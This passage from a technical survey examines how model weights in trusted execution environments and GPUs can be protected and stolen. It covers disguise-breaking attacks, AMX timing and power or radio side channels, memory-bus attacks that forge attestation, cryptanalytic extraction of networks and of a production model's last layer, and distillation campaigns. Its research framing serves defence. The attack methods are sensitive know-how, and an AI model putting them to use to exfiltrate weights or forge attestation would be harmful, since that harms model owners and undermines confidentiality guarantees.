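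ArrowCloak, a defence from the same researchers as ArrowMatch, changes the columns' directions by adding a different multiple of one secret vector to each column before permuting them. But *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) shows that all the added parts lie along the same line, which an attacker can find by examining the columns together. Once the attacker removes each column's component along that line, the columns again resemble those of the public model.

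Liu and colleagues tested this on six fine-tuned models and correctly matched 99.92% to 100% of the columns. Their copies of three classification models gave the same answer as the originals on 94.39% to 99.54% of test inputs. The attack used no queries to the protected model and took 11.5 seconds for BERT-base. But it depends on having the right public model. With an independently trained version of GPT-2, it matched only 0.09% of the columns, and the copy was right 51.83% of the time on a task with two possible answers.

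Combining the disguises does not solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues prove that any inexpensive combination of the four operations has the form

(W + S + L)DΠ

where S is a sparse mask, L a low-rank mask, D a scaling and Π a permutation. The sparse mask leaves most entries alone, and the low-rank mask affects only a few directions, so much of each column's direction survives. Using the public model and a small amount of labelled data, they built close copies of protected models with up to 1.5 billion weights.

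Older split designs kept the layers that seemed most sensitive in the enclave and sent the others to the GPU undisguised. Li and colleagues tested one design from each of five families against an attacker who had a public model. Model stealing was 3.85 to 4.56 times as accurate as when the whole network was in the enclave. With no protection, it was 4.57 times as accurate, so some of these designs gave almost no benefit.

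### A disguise labelled as encryption

The operator can read the GPU's memory, so an information-flow checker would label that memory public. It should block disguised weights from going there unless they are encrypted or the owner has declassified them. According to Zhou and colleagues, designers typically showed that a few obvious ways of reversing their disguise failed, then declared the scheme secure. In effect, they labelled the disguised weights public without a proof.

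For such a label, computational noninterference requires that no efficient attacker can tell which of two weight matrices the enclave disguised. Permuting, scaling, adding a sparse mask and adding a low-rank mask all fail this test when one matrix is all zeros and the other is an ordinary trained matrix. Permuting or scaling leaves the zeros unchanged, and a sparse mask leaves most of them in place. A low-rank mask turns the zeros into a matrix with only a few independent columns, while the masked trained matrix normally has many.

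A designer might only want to prevent a thief from building a useful copy, in which case a matrix of zeros needs no protection. Zhou and colleagues define security this way, and in their tests the attacker wins if the copy's accuracy is within five percentage points of the original's. This is a reasonable commercial goal, but a scheme's resistance to known attacks is weak evidence that it will resist the next one. ArrowCloak reduced ArrowMatch almost to the level of an attacker who sees only the model's answers, but then failed against a different attack. Zhou and colleagues propose two more disguises with similarly good results, but they have tested them only against the attack they designed for the older schemes and do not claim general security.

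ArrowCloak's designers did offer a proof. They based it on learning with errors, a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. The task is to find a secret s from a random matrix A and

b = As + e (mod q)

where e contains small random errors. To transfer this hardness to ArrowCloak, they would have to show that anyone who could recover its weights could also solve learning with errors. Liu and colleagues point out that they did something else, rewriting ArrowCloak's own equation so that it resembled the hard problem. An easy problem can resemble a hard one. In learning with errors, A is uniformly random and independent of e, whereas in ArrowCloak both depend on the private weights. The designers had checked whether the errors were large enough and followed a bell curve. All 73 protected layers of one BERT model passed both checks, and the attack still put every column back in place.

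A sound typing rule could allow a program to publish a secret vector or matrix v as v + m under these conditions:

- m is uniformly random over all the values that v could take.
- m is independent of everything the program has already published.
- The program never uses m to hide another value.

The type system of Courant and colleagues enforces a similar condition by rejecting programs that use one random value for two encryptions. The stock of ten vectors breaks the rule because its masks stop being independent after the tenth. A mask with more structure would need a proof that no efficient attacker can distinguish it from a uniform one.

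For activations, following the rule means computing a new mW for every token. Saini and colleagues found that this increased the wait for Llama-3-8B's first output token from 3.61 seconds to 187 with a 128-token prompt. With eight simultaneous requests, it reduced throughput from 18.6 tokens per second to 0.5. Their enclave code used a single thread, so a faster implementation might narrow the gap.

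The owner can also prepare the masks elsewhere, because mW does not depend on the input. Saini and colleagues suggest that a trusted server could supply single-use masks and their products. If the enclave generates each mask from a short shared seed, the server only needs to send the products. For Llama-3-8B, the products would take up about half a megabyte per token at four bytes per number. The device would then depend on a network connection, and the server would have to do as much arithmetic on the masked matrices as the GPU does.

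Computing in advance does not help the enclave hide the weights themselves. If the GPU holds W + R, where W is the weight matrix and R is a fully random matrix, the enclave has to subtract xR from the answer for each input x. It can compute xR only once the input arrives, and doing so takes as much work as computing xW. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues call the scheme secure but self-defeating.

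Liu and colleagues tested ArrowCloak with r secret vectors instead of one. For BERT-base, correcting the results then takes r/512 as much arithmetic as computing all the protected products in the enclave.

| Secret vectors | Enclave arithmetic, compared with no GPU | Copy's agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 99.54% |
| 64 | 12.5% | 95.53% |
| 256 | 50% | 74.43% |
| 512 | 100% | 48.05% |

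By the time the copy was useless, the GPU no longer saved the enclave any arithmetic.

### Putting only public weights on the GPU

TEESlice avoids the need to disguise weights. Li and colleagues argue that earlier designs failed because owners trained the model first and then looked for its sensitive part. By then, training on private data had changed weights throughout the network. TEESlice divides the model before that training begins. A public model, the backbone, goes on the GPU with its weights unchanged. The owner trains small additional pieces, or slices, on the private data and runs them only in the enclave.

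The owner can now correctly label the weights on the GPU "public", because they do not depend on the owner's data. To keep the slices small, the owner starts with large ones and prunes them while accuracy stays above a set threshold. Li and colleagues found no statistically significant loss of accuracy compared with an undivided model. Attacks on the split model did no better than attacks on a network entirely in the enclave, and the design needed a tenth of the computation of other split designs.

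They extend the method to language models using LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning that leaves a public matrix B unchanged and trains two thin matrices, A and C, beside it. The layer computes

y = xB + (xA)C

If B has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin matrices have a width of 8, the GPU does 16.8 million multiplications and the enclave about 65,500. The enclave does the same kind of arithmetic as when it removes a low-rank mask, but here the low-rank part is the secret and never leaves the enclave.

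Activations still have to cross between the enclave and the GPU. *TEESlice* extends *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023), in which the system hides this traffic with a one-time pad and checks the GPU's products with Freivalds' algorithm, a fast randomized test. Saini and colleagues later listed TEESlice among the designs they consider susceptible to their attack, because it would need precomputed masks to run large models quickly, but they did not test it. If TEESlice did reuse a fixed stock of masks, the operator could learn about activations that the slices had helped to produce. The GPU would hold no disguised weights to recover, but an operator with enough of a slice's inputs and outputs might be able to estimate the slice's weights by regression. Fresh pads would prevent this, with the overhead already described.

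TEESlice also protects only what the owner adds to a public model. A developer that trained its own model from scratch has no public backbone to put on the GPU. Attacks that compare columns with a public model do not work against such a developer, but every matrix is secret, so the whole network would have to stay in the enclave or have its weights disguised on the GPU.

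## Leakage from the values being computed

Even if an owner keeps the whole network inside an enclave and writes it as data-oblivious code, the processor still has to multiply the actual weights. The time this takes, the power it draws and the ciphertext the processor then stores in memory can all depend on the values being multiplied. These effects make up the last two rows of the leakage ladder, one for timing that depends on operands and the other for power use, emissions and signals on the memory bus.

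### Multiplications that finish sooner when weights are zero

Data-oblivious code relies on each arithmetic instruction taking the same time for every operand. In *THOR*, Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) showed that this assumption fails for Intel's Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), a matrix-multiplication unit in its recent server processors. They timed a program that performs 1,000 AMX multiplications.

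| Zeros in the operand | Average time |
|---|---|
| none | 54,005 cycles |
| half | 45,953 cycles |
| all | 38,747 cycles |

AMX probably saves time and power by skipping some of the work for zeros. An owner could not find this leak by reading the program, because the shortcut would be in the hardware. Branch-free code multiplies by zero weights to hide where they are, but AMX can reveal their positions.

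If a neuron has the weights 3 and 0, the input (1, 0) takes slightly longer to process than (0, 1), because only (1, 0) makes the neuron multiply two non-zero numbers. An attacker who repeats this comparison often enough to average out the noise can tell which weight is zero.

Dizani and colleagues tried this on a network with a single layer and 64 hidden weights. Their attacker was an unprivileged program on the same server that sent inputs to the network and timed its responses. It classified each weight as zero or nonzero, and was right for 60% of them after 5 minutes and all of them after 50. It could not tell nonzero values apart, such as 3 and −2.

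At that rate, sorting 8 billion weights into zero and non-zero would take nearly 12,000 years. This is not a firm limit, because a machine's operator can measure time more precisely than an ordinary program can. A larger obstacle is that the attacker must choose the numbers that enter the layer. A customer of a language model chooses words, which the model converts into fixed lists of numbers. The inputs to later layers also depend on weights the customer doesn't know.

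Dizani and colleagues reported the leak to Intel in May 2024, and Intel confirmed their findings. The researchers still described it as unpatched in early 2025. They argue that an SGX enclave would not help, because it does not change how long AMX takes. The same kind of shortcut can also expose users' data. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, a 2026 survey, describes an attack that predicted a network's classifications from the time the network saved by skipping multiplications.

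### A clock that slows down for some data

An instruction that takes the same number of cycles for every operand can still leak information through its running time, because the length of a cycle can change. Modern processors adjust their clock frequency to their power consumption, which depends on the data. A computation of 3 billion cycles takes 1 second at 3 gigahertz and about 1.03 seconds at 2.9. The Hertzbleed attack exploits this difference, so the attacker needs a timer but no power meter. Dizani and colleagues report that it leaked at most 10.5 bits per hour, compared with 76.8 for their own attack, and that it exploited outdated cryptographic software, not neural networks. Hertzbleed also stops working if the machine's owner turns off frequency adjustment, whereas the AMX leak persisted at a fixed frequency.

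### Weights in power and radio signals

Someone with physical access can measure power more directly. A digital circuit uses energy when its bits change, so its power consumption depends partly on how many 1s a result contains. This can reveal a weight if, for example, an attacker knows that it is either 3 or 5 and can choose the input. With inputs 1, 3 and 5, a weight of 3 gives the products 3, 9 and 15, which contain two, two and four 1s in binary. A weight of 5 gives 5, 15 and 25, which contain two, four and three. The attacker measures the power for each input and keeps the candidate whose pattern better fits the measurements. The attack works even on data-oblivious code, since it needs only a multiplication.

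In October 2026, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues used this principle in *Guess My Weight* to recover all 32 bits of one weight from a microcontroller. They succeeded in 99% of trials with 171 measurements and in every trial with 263 or more. They had first taken 50,000 measurements on the same board with known weights to learn how its power consumption varies. The network had only 67 weights, and the chip ran at 7.37 megahertz. They targeted the first weight of the first layer because the attacker sets the number it multiplies.

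Batina and colleagues introduced this kind of weight extraction in 2019, and researchers have since applied it to microcontrollers, reconfigurable chips and GPUs. GPUs are harder targets because they perform many multiplications at once, and each adds noise to the measurement of the others. In 2025, the BarraCUDA attack recovered weights from a GPU's general-purpose cores but needed millions of measurements. Language models run mainly on tensor cores, which are separate units for matrix products. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) describes the first attack on these units.

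The attack exploits the GPU's parallelism. A GPU runs threads in groups of 32, and many threads in a group multiply the same weight by different inputs at the same moment. Adding up the power that a candidate weight would cause all these threads to use predicts the GPU's power use better than considering one thread. The same weight also appears in multiplications at other moments, and combining those measurements helps further.

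| | Near the chip | At a distance |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer with an NVIDIA GPU | RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card |
| Position | probe directly over the exposed chip | antenna 1 metre away, behind glass |
| Network | two-layer image network | Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights |
| Assumed in advance | the attacker can set chosen inputs to zero | the attacker knows seven of the eight weights in a sum |
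| Recovered | all 288 weights of the first layer, 8 bits each | the eighth weight in one of three trials |

Using near-field measurements, Horvath and colleagues fully recovered one layer but did not extract the second. They give both 100,000 and 300,000 as the average number of measurements this took. For one weight, they reduced the number to about 10,000 by combining three groups of threads.

The attack at a distance is a proof of concept that Horvath and colleagues do not yet consider practical. The eighth weight had 5,106 plausible values, and after 2 million measurements the correct one ranked first in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. Without knowing the other seven weights, an attacker would have to search up to 2⁴⁴ combinations for each weight. However, the antenna measurements already show clearly how many tokens the model generated, and therefore the length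 of its answer.

An attacker may not need to recover every weight. If the owner has fine-tuned a public model with LoRA, only the thin matrices that LoRA adds are secret, and they contain far fewer weights than the model itself.

Neither experiment used a data-centre GPU such as the H100 or its confidential mode. That mode offers no obvious protection against these measurements, because the tensor cores still multiply plaintext weights. For now, the better protection is that the attack is difficult, since it requires long access to the machine and, for a language model, inputs that an attacker cannot freely choose.

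### Memory encryption that repeats its ciphertexts

Confidential virtual machines encrypt their memory, which ought to make the memory bus useless to an observer. It does so only partly, because the encryption is deterministic. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HyperTheft*, describe the general form. To store a value v at address a, the processor computes

c = P(v ⊕ m) ⊕ m, with m = T(a)

where P is a block cipher under a secret key, T turns the address into a mask m, and ⊕ is bitwise exclusive-or. Equal values at different addresses give different ciphertexts, so an observer can't count the zeros in a stored model. But nothing in the formula changes with time. Whenever the program writes the same value to the same address, the same ciphertext appears.

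This leakage can undo the protection that a branch-free ReLU provides. Suppose the program always writes the output of the earlier neuron, with weights 3 and −2 and bias 1, to the same address.

| Input | z | Answer stored | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 7) | −1 | 0 | A |
| (1, 3) | −2 | 0 | A |
| (4, 5) | 3 | 3 | B |

The program runs the same instructions each time, but the repeated ciphertext suggests that the first two inputs left the neuron inactive. An operator who can also choose the inputs could find where z changes sign by looking for the point where the ciphertext stops repeating, which is the same information a visible branch would have revealed. In practice, the cipher works on 16-byte blocks. If each output takes two bytes, eight neurons share a block, and the ciphertext repeats only when all eight outputs do.

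Peng, Li and Zhang found in *Shadows in Cipher Spaces* that Hygon's CSV, a confidential-computing technology used in China, reuses masks within a 64-byte block, so equal values at neighbouring addresses can also produce equal ciphertexts.

Yuan and colleagues studied how much a whole run of a network reveals. The weights are already in memory when the run begins, so the repeated writes come from intermediate results and reveal the weights only indirectly. They therefore trained a second network to produce weights for a substitute model that does the same job, rather than to recover the owner's weights. This second network takes the record of repeated ciphertexts as its input.

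One run was enough for a task with two classes, and Yuan and colleagues needed no queries to the protected model. They report accuracies of 77% to 97% for the substitutes, mostly on tasks with two classes, where guessing gives about 50%. On one task with ten classes, a single shallow substitute reached only 68% to 73%, and it took a vote among 21 of them to reach 91% to 94%. The targets were mostly small image networks, for which they simulated observing memory. For larger vision transformers, they produced substitutes only for the attention layers. They did not test a language model that generates text. *Cipher Steal* (2025) later used the same signal to recover users' inputs.

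According to Wilke's dissertation, Intel's SGX and TDX prevent host software from reading or writing an enclave's ciphertexts, while AMD's SEV-SNP prevents only writing. AMD has since added ciphertext hiding, which blocks reading too. These restrictions apply only to software, not to a device placed on the wires between the processor and its memory.

### A stolen attestation key

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built such a device from second-hand parts for less than $1,000. It can observe DDR5, the type of memory in current servers. They used it to attack the key that signs a machine's attestation reports, and that key is far smaller than a model.

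The signing code computes a table of values and selects entries according to the bits of a secret number. Because the encryption is deterministic, an observer can match the ciphertext of each selected entry to those of the table entries and learn the bits that selected it. Chuang and colleagues used information from a single signature to obtain an Intel attestation key from a machine that Intel's own checks reported as fully up to date.

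With that key, they could sign a report for any software on any machine, protected or not. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, then passed the checks for NVIDIA's confidential mode while running without protection. On AMD hardware, they extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine even though ciphertext hiding was available and the signing code was written to run in constant time.

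A forged attestation report matters more to a model owner than any measurement of individual weights, because an operator can use it to obtain the decryption key from the owner's key server and decrypt the whole file. The copy is exact, and the effort does not grow with the size of the model. Chuang and colleagues did not try this on a service that holds valuable weights, but they broke the check that would have to fail for it to work. A service could add checks that do not depend on the stolen signing key.

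*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), another attack on the same memory encryption, followed in September 2026. It uses a device built from $159 in parts to make selected writes to memory disappear. The processor then reads the old contents, which still decrypt correctly because the encryption lacks freshness, a guarantee that data are the latest version. DDRop does not depend on the values being computed, but it shows another protection lost with the simpler encryption.

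On TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues used the attack to switch another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, with a 50% chance of success per attempt, and then read its memory in plaintext. They also gave their own virtual machine the launch measurement of a trusted one, so that it passed attestation. A stronger integrity mode in TDX prevents the switch to debug mode but not the forged measurement. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports a more limited effect on AMD's SEV-SNP. The attacker needs one brief visit to install the device and then works entirely in software. A virtual machine in debug mode would expose any weights in its memory, along with the key to the weight file, though De Meulemeester and colleagues do not describe a test with a language model or a GPU.

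### What the countermeasures restore

None of the available countermeasures covers both rows of the ladder on hardware that can run a large model at a useful speed.

| Countermeasure | Row of the ladder it restores | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping AMX active | operand timing, for zeros in AMX | 2.59–12.33% more power |
| Processor modes with constant instruction timing | operand timing, for the instructions they cover | no figure in the studies above |
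| Fixed clock frequency | operand timing, against Hertzbleed | no figure in the studies above |
| Masking and shuffling | power and emissions, in part | not measured on GPUs in *Kraken* |
| Fresh salt on each write | memory bus, against repeated ciphertexts | slowdown below 2.5 times in Sequestered Encryption |
| Excluding physical attacks from the threat model | none | none |
| Physical control of the site | power, emissions and memory bus, against outsiders | not measured |

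**Constant timing.** Dizani and colleagues found that AMX's timing depends measurably on zeros only when the unit has been idle. They propose keeping it active, at least while an enclave is running. This uses more power but does not slow the program unless the processor reaches its power limit and throttles the unit. Manufacturers' constant-timing modes help only if they cover the instructions a network uses, so an owner relying on one should check that it includes the matrix unit. These modes also fix the number of cycles but not the length of each cycle, so they do not stop Hertzbleed. None of these measures hides power consumption from someone with a probe.

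**Masking** splits each weight into random shares and computes on them separately. Modulo 97, for example, the weight 3 can become 40 and 60, because their sum is 100. With the input 4, the two products are 63 and 46, which add up to 109, or 12 modulo 97, the same as 3·4. Each share alone is a random number, so the power used to process it reveals nothing about the weight. If the program draws new shares for every run, any repeats in their ciphertexts are no longer useful to an attacker, and a zero weight almost never appears as a zero.

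Masking a network's matrix products is straightforward in principle but adds a lot of work. The shares must be as wide as the final sum, or the sum comes out wrong. For a network with 8-bit weights and 32-bit sums, two 32-bit shares take eight times the memory of the original weight, and the program needs fresh random numbers for the whole model each time it changes the shares. ReLU and softmax need more elaborate methods because applying them to each share and adding the results gives the wrong answer. Masking also only raises the number of measurements an attacker needs, since combining measurements of both shares can still reveal the weight. Horvath and colleagues adapted their method of combining measurements from attacks on masked cryptography. They recommend metal shielding against a distant antenna, and either masking or a shuffled order of operations against a nearby probe.

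Using a new salt on every write, as Sequestered Encryption does, prevents repeated ciphertexts but is hard to scale to large memories. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers used non-deterministic encryption, but Intel switched to deterministic encryption on servers to raise the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. Even an 8-billion-weight model would not fit under the old limit. Intel has indicated that it can't change the encryption in existing processors with an update. Salt alone would not stop DDRop, because an old salted ciphertext still decrypts. The processor would also need to track which version of each block is current.

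In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), its response to TEE.fail, AMD says it plans no mitigation because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. Intel kept its earlier exclusion of such attacks in *TEE.fail* (2025), an announcement published the same day. Both companies also placed DDRop outside their threat models. These exclusions are consistent with what the companies had promised, but they do not help a model owner whose adversary is the operator, because the operator decides who may open the server.

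**Physical control of the site.** Chuang and colleagues report that some services now check that a machine is in a secure data centre, or accept only particular processors whose location they know. A list of accepted processors improves security considerably, because only the listed machines have to stay physically secure. Without a list, a key stolen from any compatible machine in the world can open the owner's weights. Someone must still guard the listed machines. De Meulemeester and colleagues say their device could be installed by rogue technicians, through tampering during delivery, or through access compelled by a government. If the operator runs the building, the check establishes where the processor is, but the owner still relies on the operator's guards. To keep the weights from the operator as well, the owner would have to give control of the racks to a party that the operator cannot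 direct.

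## What the model's answers reveal

Even if an owner closes every side channel and puts trusted guards on the racks, the service still has to send out answers. Strict noninterference would allow only answers that are the same whatever the weights are, so every useful answer that a customer can read is a declassification. The owner has to decide how many answers to release and in how much detail.

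### Three answers from one neuron

The program for the neuron with weights 3 and −2 and bias 1 passes the type checker even though it reveals the neuron's answers. A customer who knows the architecture needs only three of those answers to work out the weights and bias.

| Input | Answer | What the customer works out |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | the bias is 1 |
| (1, 0) | 4 | the first weight is 4 − 1 = 3 |
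| (1, 1) | 2 | the second weight is 2 − 4 = −2 |

The inputs have to keep the neuron's sum positive. For (0, 1), the sum is −1 and the answer is 0, which shows only that the second weight is at most −1.

### Exact recovery of small networks

In a deeper network, each answer mixes the outputs of many neurons, and subtraction is no longer enough, so attackers look for inputs at which a single ReLU switches on or off. Suppose the same neuron is in the first layer of a small network, which multiplies the neuron's output by a secret number a and adds the result to the rest of its answer. If an attacker fixes x2 at 1 and raises x1 from zero, the neuron's sum is 3·x1 − 1. The neuron stays off until x1 reaches 1/3, where the slope of the network's answer changes abruptly.

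The attacker finds this point by repeatedly halving an interval, then compares the slopes on either side of the point. The slopes differ by 3a in the direction of x1 and by −2a in the direction of x2. Dividing one difference by the other cancels a and gives the ratio of the weights. Because the sum is zero at (1/3, 1), the bias must be 1 if the weights are 3 and −2.

*Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes two remaining ambiguities, sign and scale. A neuron with weights −3 and 2 and bias −1 would produce the same change in slope but would be active on the other side, so the attacker needs a further step to find the sign. The attacker can never determine the scale, because doubling the neuron's weights and bias while halving a leaves every answer unchanged. "Exact" recovery therefore means exact up to changes that don't affect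 any answer.

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov used this method in 2020 on networks of the size trained to read handwritten digits. Its running time grew exponentially with the number of neurons. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) removed the exponential growth and applied the improved attack to an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million parameters.

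Newer attacks need less information. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) doesn't require the attacker to know the network's layout in advance. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) uses only the label the network assigns, without any scores. On networks with four and six hidden layers of 16 neurons, it recovered every neuron except those that never or almost never switch on. The copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs.

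These networks are tiny, and the method does not carry over to language models. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. A customer submits discrete tokens and so cannot change an input by a millionth to measure a slope. Language models also use other activation functions, add attention and normalization, and return answers at limited precision. They are orders of magnitude larger than any network the attacks have recovered.

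*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) partly overcomes one of those obstacles by recovering weights from a gated type of layer that many current language models use. However, the attack works on an isolated layer, and a customer of a complete model cannot choose that layer's input directly or read its output.

### One layer of a production model

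The 2024 attack by Carlini and colleagues started from a language model's last layer, which multiplies h hidden numbers by a matrix W to produce a score for each token in the vocabulary. W has one row per token. The vocabulary is much larger than h, so the scores cannot all vary independently.

If the vocabulary has three tokens, h = 2, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), then the hidden numbers (2, 5) give the scores (2, 5, 7), and (1, 3) gives (1, 3, 4). The third score is always the sum of the first two. A customer who collects enough answers will notice that only two scores vary independently, which reveals h. The relation between the scores also gives information about W.

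On a real model, the attacker collects somewhat more than h complete lists of scores, where h is the model's hidden dimension, and computes how many independent directions they span. The same calculation yields W, the weight matrix of the final layer, multiplied by an unknown h-by-h matrix. Carlini and colleagues prove that answers alone cannot determine W itself for a transformer with residual connections.

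The services they attacked did not publish complete lists. They returned the logarithms of the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and they let customers add a bias B to the scores of chosen tokens. The attacker adds a large B to four tokens, which pushes them into the top five beside an ordinary reference token R. If y is the returned logarithm and z the hidden score, then

zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

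because the term that makes the probabilities add up to 1 is the same for both tokens and cancels. Each query thus gives four scores relative to R.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues extracted the whole last layer of two older models, ada for $4 and babbage for $12. They found hidden sizes of 1,024 and 2,048, which OpenAI confirmed. For two versions of GPT-3.5, they recovered only the hidden size and estimated that extracting the full layer would cost $2,000 for one and $8,000 for the other. In the 7-billion-weight LLaMA model, the corresponding matrix has 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns, which is about 2% of the weights. They saw no obvious way to extract a second layer. After they disclosed the attack, OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block it or make it more expensive.

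### Copying behaviour instead of weights

A competitor may need only a functional copy, which has different weights and often a different architecture but does the same job well enough to sell.

High agreement between two networks' answers is poor evidence that their weights match. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) combined partial weight recovery with training on the original network's labels. Their extraction step had privileged access to the original's gradients, hidden activations and parameters. When they ran the search for signs without access to the true weights, the signs became less accurate, but the finished copy's predictions still agreed closely with the original's.

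Language models are usually copied by distillation, in which a developer sends prompts to one model and trains another on the responses. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller ones. According to CNAS (2026), a US policy institute, a developer can target specific skills by choosing which prompts to send and how many. The result depends partly on how many outputs the copier obtains and how much computing power it has for training, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

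In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A later Anthropic report covered seven laboratories. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

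These figures come from a company with a commercial interest in the issue, and they measure traffic rather than how much the copies gained. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the benefits are very uneven. They can be large where a laboratory has no training process of its own for a skill, but most distillation is more mundane processing of existing data. The evidence for later allegations about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is weaker still. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* points out that the allegations rest largely on anonymous sources, and that similar outputs do not prove that one model learned from another.

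### How many bits an observation can carry

Noninterference either holds or fails, so it is little use when some leakage is unavoidable. Quantitative information flow measures how much leaks. Its simplest result is that an observation with k possible outcomes carries at most log₂ k bits about a secret.

Suppose there are N equally likely weight files, so a blind guess is right with probability 1/N. After an observation with k possible outcomes, the attacker's best guess depends only on which outcome occurred. That allows at most k different guesses, which can be right for at most k of the N files, so the chance of success grows at most k-fold, or by log₂ k bits. A series of n such observations has at most kⁿ possible outcomes, so it reveals at most n·log₂ k bits, even if the attacker chooses each query after seeing the previous result.

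The binary search that Fischer and colleagues describe reaches this limit, because no sequence of yes-or-no tests can guarantee finding one of 16 values in fewer than four tests.

Now take a model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each. The file holds 1.12 trillion bits, or 140 gigabytes. Suppose the model has 60 mixture-of-experts layers and the operator can watch the routing, which is control flow that depends on secrets. Choosing 8 of 128 experts has about 1.43 trillion possible outcomes, and

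log₂ 1.43·10¹² ≈ 40.4

| What the attacker sees | Most bits it can carry | Fewest observations for 1.12 trillion bits |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one neuron is active | 1 | 1.12 trillion |
| One output token from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 16.6 | 67 billion |
| The experts chosen in one layer for one token | 40.4 | 28 billion |
| The experts chosen in all 60 layers for one token | about 2,420 | about 460 million |

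An operator who sees only the routing therefore needs at least 460 million tokens to obtain the whole file. A busy service processing 1,000 tokens per second would reach that number in a little over five days. The true minimum may be lower, because the calculation treats every bit of the file as unpredictable and trained weights have some regularity. A thief might also accept a version rounded to 4 bits per weight, which would reduce the minimum to about 116 million tokens.

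But the real leak must be far smaller than this upper bound. Many routing choices are predictable from the text or from one another, so they carry fewer than 40.4 bits. Some weights do not affect routing. For a given text, the experts in the last layer influence only the final scores, so watching the routing cannot reveal their weights. The attacker would also have to solve for billions of unknown weights from the choices, and the bound does not account for that difficulty.

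### Why the bound does not stop a functional copy

The 1.12 trillion bits describe one particular file, but someone copying the model could use any of a great many files that behave similarly. Even the single neuron has infinitely many exact equivalents once its output passes through another weight. A developer who already has a capable model needs much less information still, because it has to learn only what its own model lacks.

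A small fine-tuning update, such as a LoRA update of width 8 to a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, contains 65,536 numbers, or about a million bits. About 63,000 output tokens could carry that much information, compared with 67 billion for the full weight file. That many tokens may not be enough to teach a skill, but the capacity calculation cannot rule it out, so an owner cannot rely on the size of the weight file as protection against copying.

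### Rate limits

An owner that has to release answers can set the terms in a declassification policy, which specifies what a program may release, to whom, how often and in how much detail. Ordinary controls on a commercial service can be read as policies of this kind, and the bound shows what each one restricts.

If each answer is one of k possibilities, limiting an account to n answers caps the information those answers can reveal at n·log₂ k bits. Someone copying the model can exceed this cap by using more than one account, and the campaigns that Anthropic reported spread their requests across many accounts.

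| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, reported in February 2026 | over 16 million | about 24,000 | about 670 |
| Moonshot, over ten days | about 300,000 | 5,380 | about 56 |
| Alibaba, on its busiest day | almost 3 million | over 3,500 | under 860 |

In Moonshot's ten-day campaign, each account made fewer than six requests a day on average. Any request limit low enough to stop that would also stop ordinary customers. Anthropic adds that new accounts replaced the ones it banned, and that one network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. A copier can also avoid opening accounts. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have bought logs of other people's conversations from legitimate accounts.

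Limits therefore have to apply to groups of accounts, which requires detecting which accounts belong together. Anthropic did this by comparing network addresses, request metadata and patterns in the prompts. Confidential inference makes such comparisons harder because it may hide users' prompts from the owner as well as the operator. The detector would have to run inside the enclave, and each of its results would declassify something about a user. Carlini and colleagues raise a similar concern about limits meant to stop their own attack, because enforcing them against someone with many accounts requires pooling everyone's queries.

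### Rounded and withheld outputs

Rounding an answer reduces k, the number of possible outcomes, but how much this helps depends on what else the customer can control. With the five log-probabilities available, Carlini and colleagues recovered four scores per query, each to 23 bits of precision. When they saw only the chosen token, their best method still recovered 18 bits per score, using 3.7 queries per score. It again used a form of binary search, adjusting the biases until a token just became the most likely one.

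Hiding the scores made the attack about fifteen times longer but did not prevent it. Removing the bias setting, or replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, would do more, because the attack's search depends on that setting. Adding enough noise to the scores would also work but would make the model less useful. Rounding the scores does not protect small ReLU networks, even when it leaves only the label, because one attack needs only labels.

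For current language models, the most valuable output to withhold is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* describes an internal OpenAI study in which models trained on exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests than models trained on summaries of it. A service that shows customers only a summary gives less useful training data to someone trying to copy the model.

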